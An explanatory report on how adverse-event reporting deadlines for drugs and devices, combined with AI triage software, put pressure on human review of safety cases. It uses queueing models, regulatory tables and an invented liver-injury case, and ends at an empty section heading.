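# How legal reporting deadlines affect human review of cases sorted by AI

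## The deadlines, the sorting software and the human check

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm, mostly after they have gone on sale. Its basic record is the individual case safety report ("case" for short), which describes one patient's suspected adverse event with a medicine. Patients, relatives, doctors and pharmacists report events to the company that sells the drug, which writes up each case and sends it to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers of medical devices have similar duties. In both industries the law sets a reporting clock, a time limit that starts when the company learns of an event and is only days long for the most serious events.

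The number of reports has grown for decades. In *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, Ball and Dal Pan (2022), writing from inside the FDA, counted nearly two million a year from industry and several hundred thousand more directly from the public. Companies therefore use AI triage, which is software that sorts incoming cases by validity, seriousness or urgency, and so determines which ones a person sees first, or at all. A human gate is a point after triage at which a person must approve, correct or reject a case before it moves on. The deadline puts time pressure on that person, but it is not obvious how much this harms the check, if at all.

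### One case from day zero to submission

In an invented case, on Monday, March 2, 2026, a woman calls the number on the packaging of her husband's blood-pressure tablets. He is 58 and has taken the tablets for six weeks. He is now in the hospital, where the doctors have told her that part of his liver has died. She blames his drinking, not the tablets. The person who answers works for a contractor that runs the drug company's call center.

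Day zero is March 2, when the company, or a contractor acting for it, first receives the minimum information that starts the reporting period. For marketed drugs, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a section of the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires a company to report an event that is both serious and unexpected as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after it first receives the information. The deadline in this case is Tuesday, March 17, and the 15 days include 11 working days.

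First, at intake, a person or program turns the call into a record with fields for the patient's age, the drug, the dates and the event. Companies and regulators have tried AI on most parts of this work, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by experts from regulators, industry and universities convened by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). The report's examples include extracting facts from free text, translating reports, and screening scientific papers and social media for events that nobody reported directly.

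The validity check comes next. A case needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event, and the woman's call supplies all four. A simple rule can test for them. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, also from the FDA, place completeness checks among the tasks best suited to automation. But the rule can fail when information is entered in the wrong place. If the call-center agent typed "husband, 58" into the notes and left the patient fields blank, a program that tests only the fields will find no patient and mark the case invalid.

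The company must also check whether it already has the case, since the hospital pharmacist may report the same liver injury a few days later. Software does much of this matching, and Wu and colleagues cite reductions of up to 60% in manual work. If two different patients' reports are merged by mistake, one of the cases is lost.

The eCFR defines an event as serious if it results in death, immediate risk of death, hospital admission or a longer hospital stay, lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. The man is in the hospital, so his case qualifies. Other cases require medical judgment. For example, a convulsion that didn't lead to hospital admission can still count as serious if it put the patient in danger and might have needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

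Then somebody compares the event with the drug's label. If the label for these tablets mentions only raised liver enzymes, a common laboratory finding, then the death of liver tissue is unexpected. The regulation gives a nearly identical example, in which tissue death is unexpected because it is more severe than the raised enzymes or hepatitis listed on the label. A program that only matched liver-related words would classify it as expected. Coding also affects the result, because the company has to translate "part of his liver has died" into a term from MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for such reports. A vague term such as "liver disorder" hides the severity that makes the event unexpected. Wu and colleagues note that one coding system built on large language models reached 87% to 90% accuracy, which leaves a person to catch errors in at least one term in ten.

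The 15-day deadline applies whatever the wife thinks about the drinking, because the US definition covers any adverse event associated with the drug's use, whether or not anyone considers the drug responsible. For some sources, such as postmarketing studies, the company must send a 15-day report only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. A medical reviewer still assesses causality in the liver case, weighing the timing, the alcohol and any other medicines. Wu and colleagues regard this step as the hardest to automate. In their small pilot, a language model tended to classify ambiguous cases as suitable for a causality judgment when human reviewers had declined to make one.

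At medical review, a physician or other qualified reviewer reads the whole case, including the narrative, which an AI may have drafted. Under one company's written procedure, which the FDA cites in its letter *Novo Nordisk Inc. MARCS-CMS 717576* (2026), most serious cases enter this review by day 9 and leave it by day 10. On that schedule, the reviewer of the liver case would have until Thursday, March 12, leaving five days to correct and send the report. The report is transferred between databases, and since October 1, 2026, the FDA has required companies that submit through its electronic gateway to use a single data format, E2B(R3).

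AI can sort or draft at every one of these steps, so the company must choose where to put the human checks. Section 314.80 requires the company to review all safety information promptly and to keep written procedures, but it does not explicitly require a human signature on each case. The reasons for requiring one are the software's error rate and professional guidance. Ball and Dal Pan argue that a person must review an algorithm's output when it identifies reportable cases, so that the company neither misses true events nor submits false ones. Wu and colleagues want final decisions to stay under human oversight. CIOMS distinguishes a human in the loop, who reaches the decision together with the machine, from a human on the loop, who checks a result the machine has already produced. It recommends closer oversight where an error would do more damage. For the liver case, it would be prudent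 to have a human check whenever the software proposes to reject the case or move it to a slower track, at medical review, and at release.

### The clocks

The most familiar reporting deadline is 15 days, but there are several others, and they do not all start counting from the same moment. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* covers drugs still in trials. An IND, or investigational new drug application, is the filing under which a sponsor tests a drug in people. US device makers follow Medical Device Reporting. Its main deadline is in the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* and its faster one is in section 803.53, on 5-day reports. European device makers follow Article 87 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the EU Medical Device Regulation. European drug companies follow Article 107 of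 Directive 2001/83/EC, as amended in 2010, which applies the shorter deadline to every serious case, whether or not the label mentions the event.

| Product and place | Event | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketed drugs, US | Serious and unexpected | 15 calendar days | Company's initial receipt of the information | eCFR, 21 CFR 314.80, as of July 13, 2026 |
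| Marketed drugs, US | All other events the periodic reports cover | Quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly | The drug's approval date | Same section |
| Drugs in trials, US | Unexpected and fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | 7 calendar days | Sponsor's initial receipt | eCFR, 21 CFR 312.32, as of July 16, 2026 |
| Drugs in trials, US | Serious and unexpected suspected reaction, and certain other serious risks | 15 calendar days | Sponsor's decision that the information qualifies | Same section |
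| Medicines, EU | Serious | 15 days | Company's knowledge of the event | Directive 2001/83/EC, Article 107 |
| Medicines, EU | Non-serious, occurring in the EU | 90 days | Company's knowledge of the event | Same article |
| Devices, US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 calendar days | Manufacturer becomes aware | eCFR, 21 CFR 803.50, as of June 8, 2026 |
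| Devices, US | Event that needs remedial action against an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or an FDA written request | 5 work days | Manufacturer becomes aware of the need, or of an event the request covers | eCFR, 21 CFR 803.53, as of June 8, 2026 |
| Devices, EU | Serious incident | 15 days | Manufacturer becomes aware | European Union, Article 87, 2017 text |
| Devices, EU | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days | Manufacturer becomes aware | Same article |
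| Devices, EU | Serious public health threat | 2 days | Manufacturer becomes aware of the threat | Same article |

The US deadlines for drug reports have long been stable. The government last amended the section on marketed drugs in June 2014, and the section on trials dates from September 2010. The EU deadlines for device reports are still those set in 2017, although the EU has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version is dated July 19, 2026. The European Commission has proposed doubling the 15-day deadline for less severe incidents. That proposal was still awaiting adoption in January, when *EU officials detail proposed MDR, IVDR revisions* (Al-Faruque, 2026) described it.

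Under the eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*, a device manufacturer becomes aware of an event that falls under the 30-day rule when any of its employees does. If a sales representative hears that an infusion pump injured a patient, the 30 days start then, even if the complaints department learns of it a week later. A drug distributor that chooses to send a serious report to the drug's main license holder instead of the FDA has five calendar days to do so.

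The 15-day clock for trials starts only once the sponsor has determined that the information qualifies for reporting, so time a case spends waiting for that decision does not count against the 15 days. The sponsor must still review all safety information promptly, but "promptly" is not defined as a number of days. A trial case that software ranks last may therefore wait before its 15 days begin, whereas for a marketed drug the legal time runs while the case waits. Trial cases involving a death or a threat to life are an exception, because their seven-day limit runs from first receipt.

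New information about a case creates another deadline. Suppose the hospital sends the biopsy result for the liver case on March 20. The company must then send the FDA a follow-up report within 15 calendar days, by Saturday, April 4. For US devices, the period is 30 calendar days under section 803.56 of the eCFR, which covers supplemental reports. The new deadline does not extend the first one, so the initial report was still due on March 17. One patient's case can therefore have two or more deadlines, and each follow-up takes more of a reviewer's time.

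A report can be due before the case is fully understood. Article 87 expressly allows an incomplete first report where speed requires it, and the American rules provide for later supplements. But the decision to put a case on the fast track cannot wait, and AI triage shapes that decision most directly.

### Why a wrong "non-serious" is worse than a wrong "serious"

If the software wrongly marks a trivial rash as serious, the case goes to the front of the line. A reviewer opens it within days, sees the mistake and moves it down. The company loses a few minutes or, at worst, sends the regulator an unnecessary report.

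If the software marks the liver case non-serious, the legal deadline does not move, because the woman already reported the hospital admission in her call and the 15 days run from receipt of that information. But the company now handles the case on a slower schedule. For a US drug in its first three years on the market, non-serious cases go into a quarterly report due within 30 days of the quarter's end, so a case that arrives at the start of a quarter can wait about four months. After three years the report becomes annual and is due within 60 days of the approval anniversary, so the wait can approach fourteen months. In the EU the limit would be 90 days. Wrongly marking a case "expected" has the same effect in the United States, but not for medicines in Europe. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page also describes a slower schedule for US devices, a voluntary program under which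 eligible manufacturers send summary reports quarterly.

Some misclassified cases have no later reporting deadline. The FDA's periodic reports do not cover foreign marketing experience, apart from cases already sent as 15-day reports. If the woman had called from Brazil about a drug also sold in the United States, wrongly marking her husband's case "non-serious" would have removed it from US reporting altogether. Wrongly marking a case "invalid" has the same effect wherever the case comes from. No report is due, and nobody has a reason to reopen the file unless the company audits its rejected cases. Such mistakes also happen without AI. The FDA found that staff and contractors at Novo Nordisk had wrongly rejected or invalidated serious cases.

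The usual score for such software conceals the difference. Ball and Dal Pan report that a published seriousness classifier reached F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.79. F1 combines recall (the share of truly serious cases that the software finds) with precision (the share of its "serious" labels that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 formula treats precision and recall symmetrically. If 200 of 1,000 cases are serious, a classifier with recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.69 misses 20 serious cases and raises about 80 false alarms. A classifier with those two figures swapped misses 62 and raises about 15, yet both have an F1 of 0.78. Under a reporting deadline, the second is far more dangerous because it puts about three times as many serious cases on the slow track. The published scores predate today's language models, which may well do better, but a company still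 could not tell from a higher F1 whether the remaining errors were mostly missed cases or false alarms.

Under Article 87, a device manufacturer that is uncertain whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the normal time. The American section on marketed drugs has no such rule, although a company can adopt the same policy.

Flagging everything doesn't solve the problem, however. Ball and Dal Pan point out that a system with too many false positives sends regulators noise that makes real signals harder to find. It also fills the urgent queue. When a company lowers its threshold to avoid missing cases, its reviewers spend more time on trivial rashes and, with a fixed deadline, may have too little left for a case of liver injury.

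### From the deadline to a worse check

A human check protects patients only if the reviewer can disagree with the software and sometimes does. Automation bias means accepting wrong automated output, or missing what the automation missed, when the person could have judged correctly. The first is an error of commission, as when the software marks the liver case "expected" and the reviewer approves it despite knowing that the drug's label mentions only raised enzymes. The second is an error of omission, as when the AI's summary leaves out that the man had also started an antifungal drug and the reviewer doesn't check the call notes, where they would have noticed it. Wu and colleagues warn of summaries like this, which read smoothly but leave out clinically important details.

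CIOMS adds that the risk may be greatest with tools that did well in validation. This is plausible, because a reviewer who has seen the software be right several hundred times in a row has good reason to trust it, even though that trust is misplaced in the rare cases the human check is meant to catch.

Experimenters usually measure something narrower, overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. It is easy to count, but the count must be compared with how often reviewers make the same mistake without AI. Suppose the AI labels a serious case non-serious, and 30 of 100 reviewers agree. If 12 of 100 make the same mistake without AI, only 18 of the 30 errors can reasonably be attributed to the advice. Without an unaided group, researchers cannot tell whether reviewers erred because the AI misled them or because the case was hard.

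Fatigue is the decline in attention and judgment that comes with long work, monotonous work or lack of sleep. It is distinct from time pressure, though both can lead to the same mistake. A tired reviewer with plenty of time for a case may still read past the word "hospital", as may a rested one who has only four minutes.

A simple example shows how a deadline could cause all of this. A reviewer has seven hours a day for medical review and 14 cases, so each gets 30 minutes. Then a news story about the drug brings in more calls, and for two weeks she faces 21 cases a day, each with its own due date. She can cut the time per case to 20 minutes, keep to 30 minutes and work ten and a half hours, or give 14 cases their full half hour and approve the AI's version of the other seven almost unread. The deadline thus worsens the check through less time per case, longer hours or more trust in the AI.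 Real reviewers presumably combine these options, and one leads to another, since a reviewer in her tenth hour is also more tempted to accept the AI's draft.

Handling more cases with sorting software doesn't always weaken the human check. If a good draft saves ten minutes of typing, a reviewer may check a case as thoroughly in 20 minutes as in 30 without the software, and then the extra cases do no harm. But CIOMS warns that substandard tools can take more effort to check than they save. Deadlines can also help, since a case with no due date can lie untouched for months, and a late check is sometimes as useless as a careless one. The effect on review depends on how far the workload exceeds the reviewers' capacity, how long this lasts, and which parts of the review they cut first.

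No published study appears to follow the whole chain from legal deadline to missed harm. The law sets the same deadlines for every company, so a researcher cannot assign ten days to some and thirty to others. Cases that someone wrongly marked invalid leave few traces, because nobody goes back to them. Even the right answer can be in dispute. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that human experts fully agree on a yes-or-no causality judgment in only about 61% of cases. The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of research. Queueing theory can show when a fixed deadline and a rising load produce a backlog, but it represents the reviewer only as a server with a given speed. Laboratory experiments can vary the time limit and plant wrong advice, though usually with volunteers who don't have to think about a patient or an inspector. Research on fatigue covers long shifts, but mostly in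 other occupations. Natural experiments cover real officials deciding cases close to a due date, often without any AI. Inspection records come from the right companies, but they document lateness far better than wrong approvals that went out on time.

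## Theory: what happens to a review queue with a fixed deadline

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. In its simplest models, cases arrive at irregular times and one reviewer handles them one at a time while the rest wait. With a few numbers about a team's workload, anyone can use these models to estimate how long a case will wait and compare that with the reporting deadline. In newer models, the reviewer can also choose how carefully to check, and the conclusions rest on more assumptions.

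### Utilization and waiting time

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reviewer has 420 minutes a day for review and needs 10 minutes per case on average, so she can finish about 42 cases a day. An average of 38 cases arrive each day and take 380 minutes to review. Her utilization (the share of available time that arriving work takes up) is therefore 380/420, or about 90%.

With 40 spare minutes a day, she might seem to need no queue at all. But she loses those minutes in quiet hours and cannot get them back when six cases arrive together. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait when arrivals are random and independent of each other:

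W = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × S

- W is the average time a case waits before its review starts.
- S is the average time a review takes, here 10 minutes.
- ρ (rho) is utilization, which equals λ, the rate at which cases arrive, multiplied by S.
- c² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean, so it is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution, which has many short reviews and a few long ones.

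The formula follows from the work ahead of a newly arrived case. The reviewer must first finish any case in hand, which takes on average W₀ = λ × (average of the squared review time) / 2. The review time is squared because a new case is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. She must then review the cases already waiting. By Little's law, their average number is the arrival rate times the average wait, λW. Each takes S on average, so together they take λWS = ρW. So W = W₀ + ρW, which gives W = W₀ / (1 − ρ), a shorter form of the formula above.

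With exponential review times, the average wait at 38 cases a day is 9.5 × 1 × 10 = 95 minutes. The term ρ / (1 − ρ) makes the wait climb steeply as the spare time runs out:

| Arrivals a day | Utilization | Average wait | Cases that wait over one working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71% | 25 minutes | Almost none |
| 38 | 90% | 95 minutes | 1.7% |
| 40 | 95% | 200 minutes | 13% |
| 41 | 98% | 410 minutes | 36% |

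The wait also grows when review times vary more, even if their average stays the same. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the wait at 38 cases a day would be 48 minutes. If nine cases in ten took 5 minutes and the tenth took 55, the average review would still take 10 minutes, but the wait would be 154 minutes. Pharmacovigilance is probably closer to the second pattern, since a report of a trivial rash takes far less time to read than a report of a liver injury with hospital records.

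None of these waits is long enough to cause a missed 15-day deadline. The period allowed for the liver case contained 11 working days, and even at 41 arrivals a day only about one case in 60,000 would wait that long. Clustered arrivals lengthen the waits, but not enough to change this. John Kingman's approximation accounts for clustering by replacing (1 + c²) / 2 with the average of two c² terms, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for review times. If the gaps had four times the variability of random arrivals, the wait at 38 cases a day would be about four hours.

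### When more work arrives than the reviewer can do

Now suppose that a news story about the drug raises arrivals to 60 cases a day for 30 working days. Reviewing them takes 600 minutes a day, but the reviewer has only 420, so utilization is 143%. The formula no longer applies because there is no stable average, and the backlog grows by 18 cases a day. After 30 days it reaches 540 cases, or about 13 working days of work. A case that arrives then and is reviewed in order of arrival will pass its 15-calendar-day deadline before anyone opens it.

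How soon the surge makes reviews late depends on how much of the 15 days the company allows for medical review. If it allows one working day, new cases start to miss that limit on the third day of the surge. If the reviewer had all 11 working days, the first late cases would be those arriving on day 26. Real companies fall in between, because intake, coding and submission also take up part of the 15 days.

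New cases continue to miss the 15-day deadline for about 20 working days after the surge ends. With arrivals back at 38 a day, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only four cases a day and needs 135 working days, more than six months, to clear all 540. If every case has the 15-day deadline, roughly 1,000 are late, and about three quarters of those arrive after the news story has died down. A company that brings in temporary reviewers only while the calls are coming in may therefore let them go too early.

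So a sustained surge in cases causes reviewers to miss a 15-day deadline, but ordinary random variation does not. With a one-day internal deadline, reviewers start missing it within days of a surge beginning, and at 95% utilization they miss it for one case in eight even without a surge.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the same limit as a general condition on accountable human review:

V × L ≤ C

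V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. In the surge, V × L is 600 and C is 420, so the coverage ratio, C / (V × L), is 0.70. The reviewer can review 70% of the cases at the required depth, review all of them less thoroughly, or do something in between. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the required depth is hard to measure, and a manager can remove any backlog from the calculation by assuming a smaller L.

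Slow growth has the same effect as a surge, but later. Naito proves that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. The illustrative reviewer, with 42 places for 38 cases, would have more cases than places after about a year if reports grew by 10% a year. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping the work that institutions such as patent offices admit to review. A drug company cannot do this, because its reporting deadline runs from when it receives a report.

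### Reviewing faster

The other way to keep up with 60 cases a day is to spend less time on each. Dividing 420 minutes by 60 cases gives 7 minutes per case, but reviews must average slightly less than that, because at 100% utilization random variation alone would make the queue grow.

To estimate what this costs in accuracy, one needs a curve that links review time to missed errors. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical study of AI-assisted work, use this one:

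p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × exp(−κr)

Here p(r) is the chance that an AI output still contains an undetected error after r minutes of review. Without review the chance is p₀, and p∞ is the part that no amount of review would remove. The reviewer's skill is κ (kappa). A more skilled reviewer catches more errors per minute, and any reviewer catches the most in the early minutes.

For the illustration, let p(r) = 0.005 + 0.045 × exp(−0.2r). Five percent of outputs then contain an error, and review misses a tenth of those errors however long it takes. At 10 minutes per case, the chance of a missed error is 1.11%, so reviewers miss about 0.42 errors a day across 38 cases. At 7 minutes, the chance is 1.61%, so they miss about 0.97 errors a day across 60 cases. Missed errors more than double, but nearly half of the increase comes from the larger number of cases and would have occurred even at 10 minutes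 per case.

During the surge, the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 78% to 68%, but the number she catches rises from about 1.5 a day to 2.0. A manager who looks only at the corrections on file could easily conclude that she is doing better than before.

Over the 30 days, the shorter reviews let through about nine errors that full reviews of the same 1,800 cases would have caught. Full reviews would leave a backlog of 540 cases. Which is worse depends on the errors. Nine misspelled drug names matter less than 540 delayed cases, but nine liver injuries wrongly left on the slow track could matter more. The curve's values are also assumed, and nobody appears to have measured such a curve for reviewers of safety cases.

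Bartolucci and Vivo then ask what a rational reviewer would do. Suppose she glances at a draft and judges that it contains an error with probability π. Each further minute of review has a cost, θ (theta), because it delays every case behind this one. An error that escapes has a cost K. She chooses the review time r that minimizes

θr + Kπ × exp(−κr)

The reviewer does best to stop when the benefit of one more minute equals the value of the time it takes. If π is below θ / (κK), even the first minute isn't worth spending, and she passes the draft without review. Above that threshold, she spends (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ) minutes on it. As the queue gets longer, θ rises, which raises the threshold so that she reviews fewer drafts, and shortens each remaining review.

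The same equations also imply that if review could in principle catch every error, each draft she reviews ends up with the same remaining risk, equal to the threshold. A busier queue raises that threshold, which makes the reviewed drafts less safe as well as the unreviewed ones.

In one of their numerical examples, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate fixed but make risky drafts more common. The drafts then take more time to check and correct, so each minute of the reviewer's time becomes more valuable, and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer now passes a draft with a 25% chance of error without reading it, though she would have checked it before. A safety surge could resemble this example if a new kind of injury brings in more cases and also makes them harder to classify. However, Bartolucci and Vivo note that a higher load raises θ only if the equations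 are well behaved, since shorter reviews also free up time.

Older theory supports the same conclusion. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models someone who runs imperfect tests one after another while customers wait. The best policy is to keep testing only while the answer is uncertain enough, and the range of uncertainty that justifies another test shrinks as the line grows. Sometimes the best decision goes against the test results.

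People may not follow this policy. In a laboratory test of such a model, *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped too early when the line was short and too late when it was long. The result was lower accuracy and more congestion than under the best policy. If reviewers of safety cases behave similarly, they would shorten their checks less in a surge than the rational model implies, and more of the damage would be late reports. They would also check too little on quiet days, when a careful check would barely delay other cases.

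"Rational" here also depends on whose losses count. Wrong approvals are discovered less often than late reports, so a company that counts only the errors it expects to hear about will set K too low. Even if its reviewers follow the formula perfectly, they will check less than patients would want.

### Whether AI shortens the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo show that software which saves time on most cases need not shorten the wait. In their model, the human time spent on an AI-assisted case is the review time plus, if the reviewer misses an error, the time to repair the damage later. For a safety report, the repair might be a corrected submission, an internal investigation, or a call back to the hospital. Most cases take less time but a few take much more, which raises c² in the waiting-time formula.

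In the paper's main example, handling a case by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15% of cases come back for repairs that average more than two hours. The mean handling time falls to 51 minutes, while c² rises to 1.25. If one case arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though the team spends less time working.

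The result reverses as the team gets busier. At 0.9 cases an hour, the wait is nearly five hours by hand and about three with AI, because the time saved keeps the team below the load at which waits rise steeply. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 cases an hour. AI with occasional time-consuming failures therefore shortens waits most when the team is close to overload, and can lengthen them when the team has time to spare. The longer waits in a quiet team would rarely matter for a 15-day deadline, but they could for a one-day slot.

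For an overloaded team, a simpler condition determines whether AI can help at all:

review time + (chance of an escaped error × average repair time) < time by hand

The condition doesn't depend on how quickly the AI writes its draft. Even when the condition is met, the reviewer keeps up only if the AI handles a large enough share of the cases. Suppose that in the surge of 60 cases a day, a new tool cuts the human time per case from 10 minutes to 6, including repairs. The reviewer then keeps up only if more than 75% of the cases go through the tool. If the tool cuts the time only to 8 minutes, the reviewer falls behind even when every case goes through it, because 60 cases still take 480 minutes.

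These calculations are wrong if the errors are repaired elsewhere. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when undetected errors fall on customers, auditors or later reporting periods. The most dangerous errors in pharmacovigilance are of this kind. If the software wrongly marks a case invalid and a reviewer approves that with little scrutiny, the case creates no further work for anyone. The mistake then appears as an efficiency gain in the measures a manager usually has, such as minutes per case and backlog size.

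### What sorting can and cannot do

AI triage changes the order of the queue but adds no review time, which limits how much it can reduce waits. In *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, Kleinrock (1965) proved that the sum of each group's average wait, weighted by its share of the workload, is the same for every ordering rule in a large class. The rules in this class cannot use advance knowledge of how long each case will take. As Virtamo explains in the lecture notes *Priority queues*, shortening one group's wait therefore lengthens another's.

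There are three common ways to order a queue of safety cases. In first-come order, the oldest case is reviewed next. In most-urgent-first order, the reviewer takes every case that the software has flagged as serious before any other. In earliest-deadline-first order, the reviewer takes the case with the nearest due date. If all cases have the same time limit, earliest-deadline-first order is the same as first-come order, as *Convex comparison of service disciplines in real time queues* (2007) points out. The two orders differ when serious cases are due in 15 days and non-serious ones in 90, as for medicines in the EU.

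The table compares them for the illustrative reviewer, who finishes each case before starting the next. The software flags a fifth of all cases as serious.

| Order | Flagged case, 38 arrivals a day | Missed serious case, 38 a day | Flagged case, day 15 of the surge | Missed serious case, day 15 of the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 95 minutes | 95 minutes | 6.4 working days | 6.4 working days |
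| Most urgent first | 11 minutes | 116 minutes | 14 minutes | 9 working days |
| Earliest deadline first | 11 minutes | 116 minutes | 14 minutes | 9 working days |

The ordinary-day figures come from a standard extension of the waiting-time formula. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses the same extension for X-ray and scan reading. A flagged case waits W₀ / (1 − ρ₁), where ρ₁ is the utilization from flagged cases alone. Every other case waits W₀ / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]. The weighted average of the two is still 95 minutes, as Kleinrock's law requires.

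Sorting works very well for correctly flagged cases. In the surge, they take only 120 of the reviewer's 420 minutes, so she sees nearly all of them the same day while lower-ranked cases pile up. A team that sorts accurately can therefore meet the 15-day deadline for serious cases at a load that would cause it to miss the deadline if it reviewed cases in order of arrival.

A serious case that the software misses waits in the slow group, behind every flagged case that arrives before its turn. Under either sorted order, it waits longer than it would have without the software. With sorting, the first such cases to miss the 15-day deadline are those that arrive on day 19 of the surge, compared with day 26 in first-come order.

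Averages conceal this. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, give the average wait of all truly urgent cases as

W(urgent) = sensitivity × W(flagged) + (1 − sensitivity) × W(not flagged)

where sensitivity is another name for recall. At a sensitivity of 90%, the illustrative reviewer's serious cases wait 21.5 minutes on average on an ordinary day, down from 95. But more than half of that total waiting falls on the missed tenth, each of which waits 116 minutes.

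Flagging more cases reduces the number missed, but those still missed wait longer. If the software flags 60% of cases instead of 20%, a flagged case waits 20 minutes and an unflagged one 208. Mastrianni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated radiology department with software that flags one type of stroke. As they made the software flag more readily, the time saved for that stroke first grew and then shrank, while the delay for patients with a different brain bleed grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. In another simulation, they added an urgent kind of bleed that neither of the two installed programs was designed to detect, and those patients waited considerably longer than they would have without AI. The counterpart in drug safety would be a reaction that the software's makers did not anticipate, and the reporting system exists to find such reactions.

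The two sorted orders have the same figures in the table because every serious case there is due before every non-serious one. They diverge as cases age. Under most-urgent-first order, an unflagged case may never reach the front while flagged ones keep arriving. It eventually does under earliest-deadline-first order, but that order uses the due date implied by the software's label. If the liver case were wrongly given a 90-day due date, every 15-day case arriving in the next 75 days would go ahead of it. A reviewer with a permanent backlog might not open it until two months after the true deadline.

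Theorists favor taking the job with the earliest deadline first. Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues (2011), in *Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging*, proved that this order minimizes the work lost to expired deadlines when the server works on each job only until its deadline. But a company cannot drop a late safety report, which changes the result under overload. If all cases have a 15-day clock and the illustrative reviewer takes the nearest due date first, roughly 1,000 reports are late, though none by more than about two working days. From about day 37, seven working days after the surge ends, she works only on overdue cases while newer ones become overdue. If she set each case aside once it became overdue, only about 80 would be late, but those would wait for months if she left them until last. Queueing theory does not settle whether many slightly late reports are better than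 fewer very late ones.

A better ordering rule takes the software's mistakes into account. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies reviewers of online posts whose queue depends on an AI's guess at each post's type. The obvious rule sets priorities by how quickly the reviewer can handle each type and how much harm its delay does, and treats the AI's guess as correct. The paper's rule instead uses the classifier's known error rates to estimate the mix of true types in each pile. The paper proves that this rule is close to the best possible when the queue is very busy and the harm from delay grows at an increasing rate. Applied to safety cases, the rule would treat an old pile marked "non-serious" as containing some serious cases. If one case in 100 is serious, a backlog of 540 contains about five, and as they near day 15 the reviewer should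 turn to that pile before the flagged cases that arrived that morning. The company would need to know the error rate, so it would have to regularly check a sample of the cases the software marks non-serious.

Sorting reduces the reviewer's work only if some cases skip human review. In the surge, she could keep spending 10 minutes on each case she checks if at least 18 of the 60 daily cases went through unchecked. If those 18 were chosen at random, about 1.4 errors would get through each day, compared with 0.97 when she hurries through all 60. Skipping cases lets fewer errors through than hurrying only if the software can pick out cases with an error rate below about 2.4%, half the average. A company can test whether its software can do this.

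How many cases should skip human review also depends on how busy the day is. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticize the common practice of sending posts to human review when the AI's score falls between two fixed thresholds. Fixed thresholds overfill the queue on busy days and leave reviewers idle on quiet ones, when they could be catching the AI's mistakes. Their alternative sends a post to a human only if the expected harm of relying on the AI exceeds the delay that one more review would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. This is uncomfortable for safety reports, because how much human scrutiny a patient's case received would depend on how many other people had called that week.

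### What the models leave out

The waiting-time formula contains no deadline, so its result has to be compared separately with the number of days allowed. The rational-reviewer model penalizes waiting, but by the same amount for every hour. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, for example, a company faces no legal penalty on day 14 but is in violation on day 16. A reviewer who thinks in these terms might check cases at full length for most of the period and then rush, which a model with a constant hourly penalty cannot reproduce.

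The models also treat the team as a single pool of attention, which Bartolucci and Vivo name as one of their main simplifications. AI may reduce the workload of the junior staff who enter data while overloading the few physicians who approve cases. Utilization for the whole department is then misleading. Splitting work among several reviewers reduces random waits, but it does not fix a sustained overload.

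Their model also assumes that an error missed in a long review does as much harm as one missed in a short review. If a careful reader catches the worst errors first, cutting the last three minutes of a review does less harm than the number of missed errors implies. However, the illustration treats errors as independent, which could understate the harm. A program that misreads one drug's label may get every case for that drug wrong in the same week, perhaps the week of the news story.

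Models of this kind have had some testing of their predictions about waiting times. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compared a queueing model with real data on lung scan readings, and the time saved by AI varied with the radiologists' workflow much as the model predicted. The link between review time and accuracy has no comparable support. Under the curve p(r), a reviewer catches the same share of errors in seven minutes whether she is fresh or tired, and however much she has come to trust the software.

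## Experiments on AI advice under time pressure

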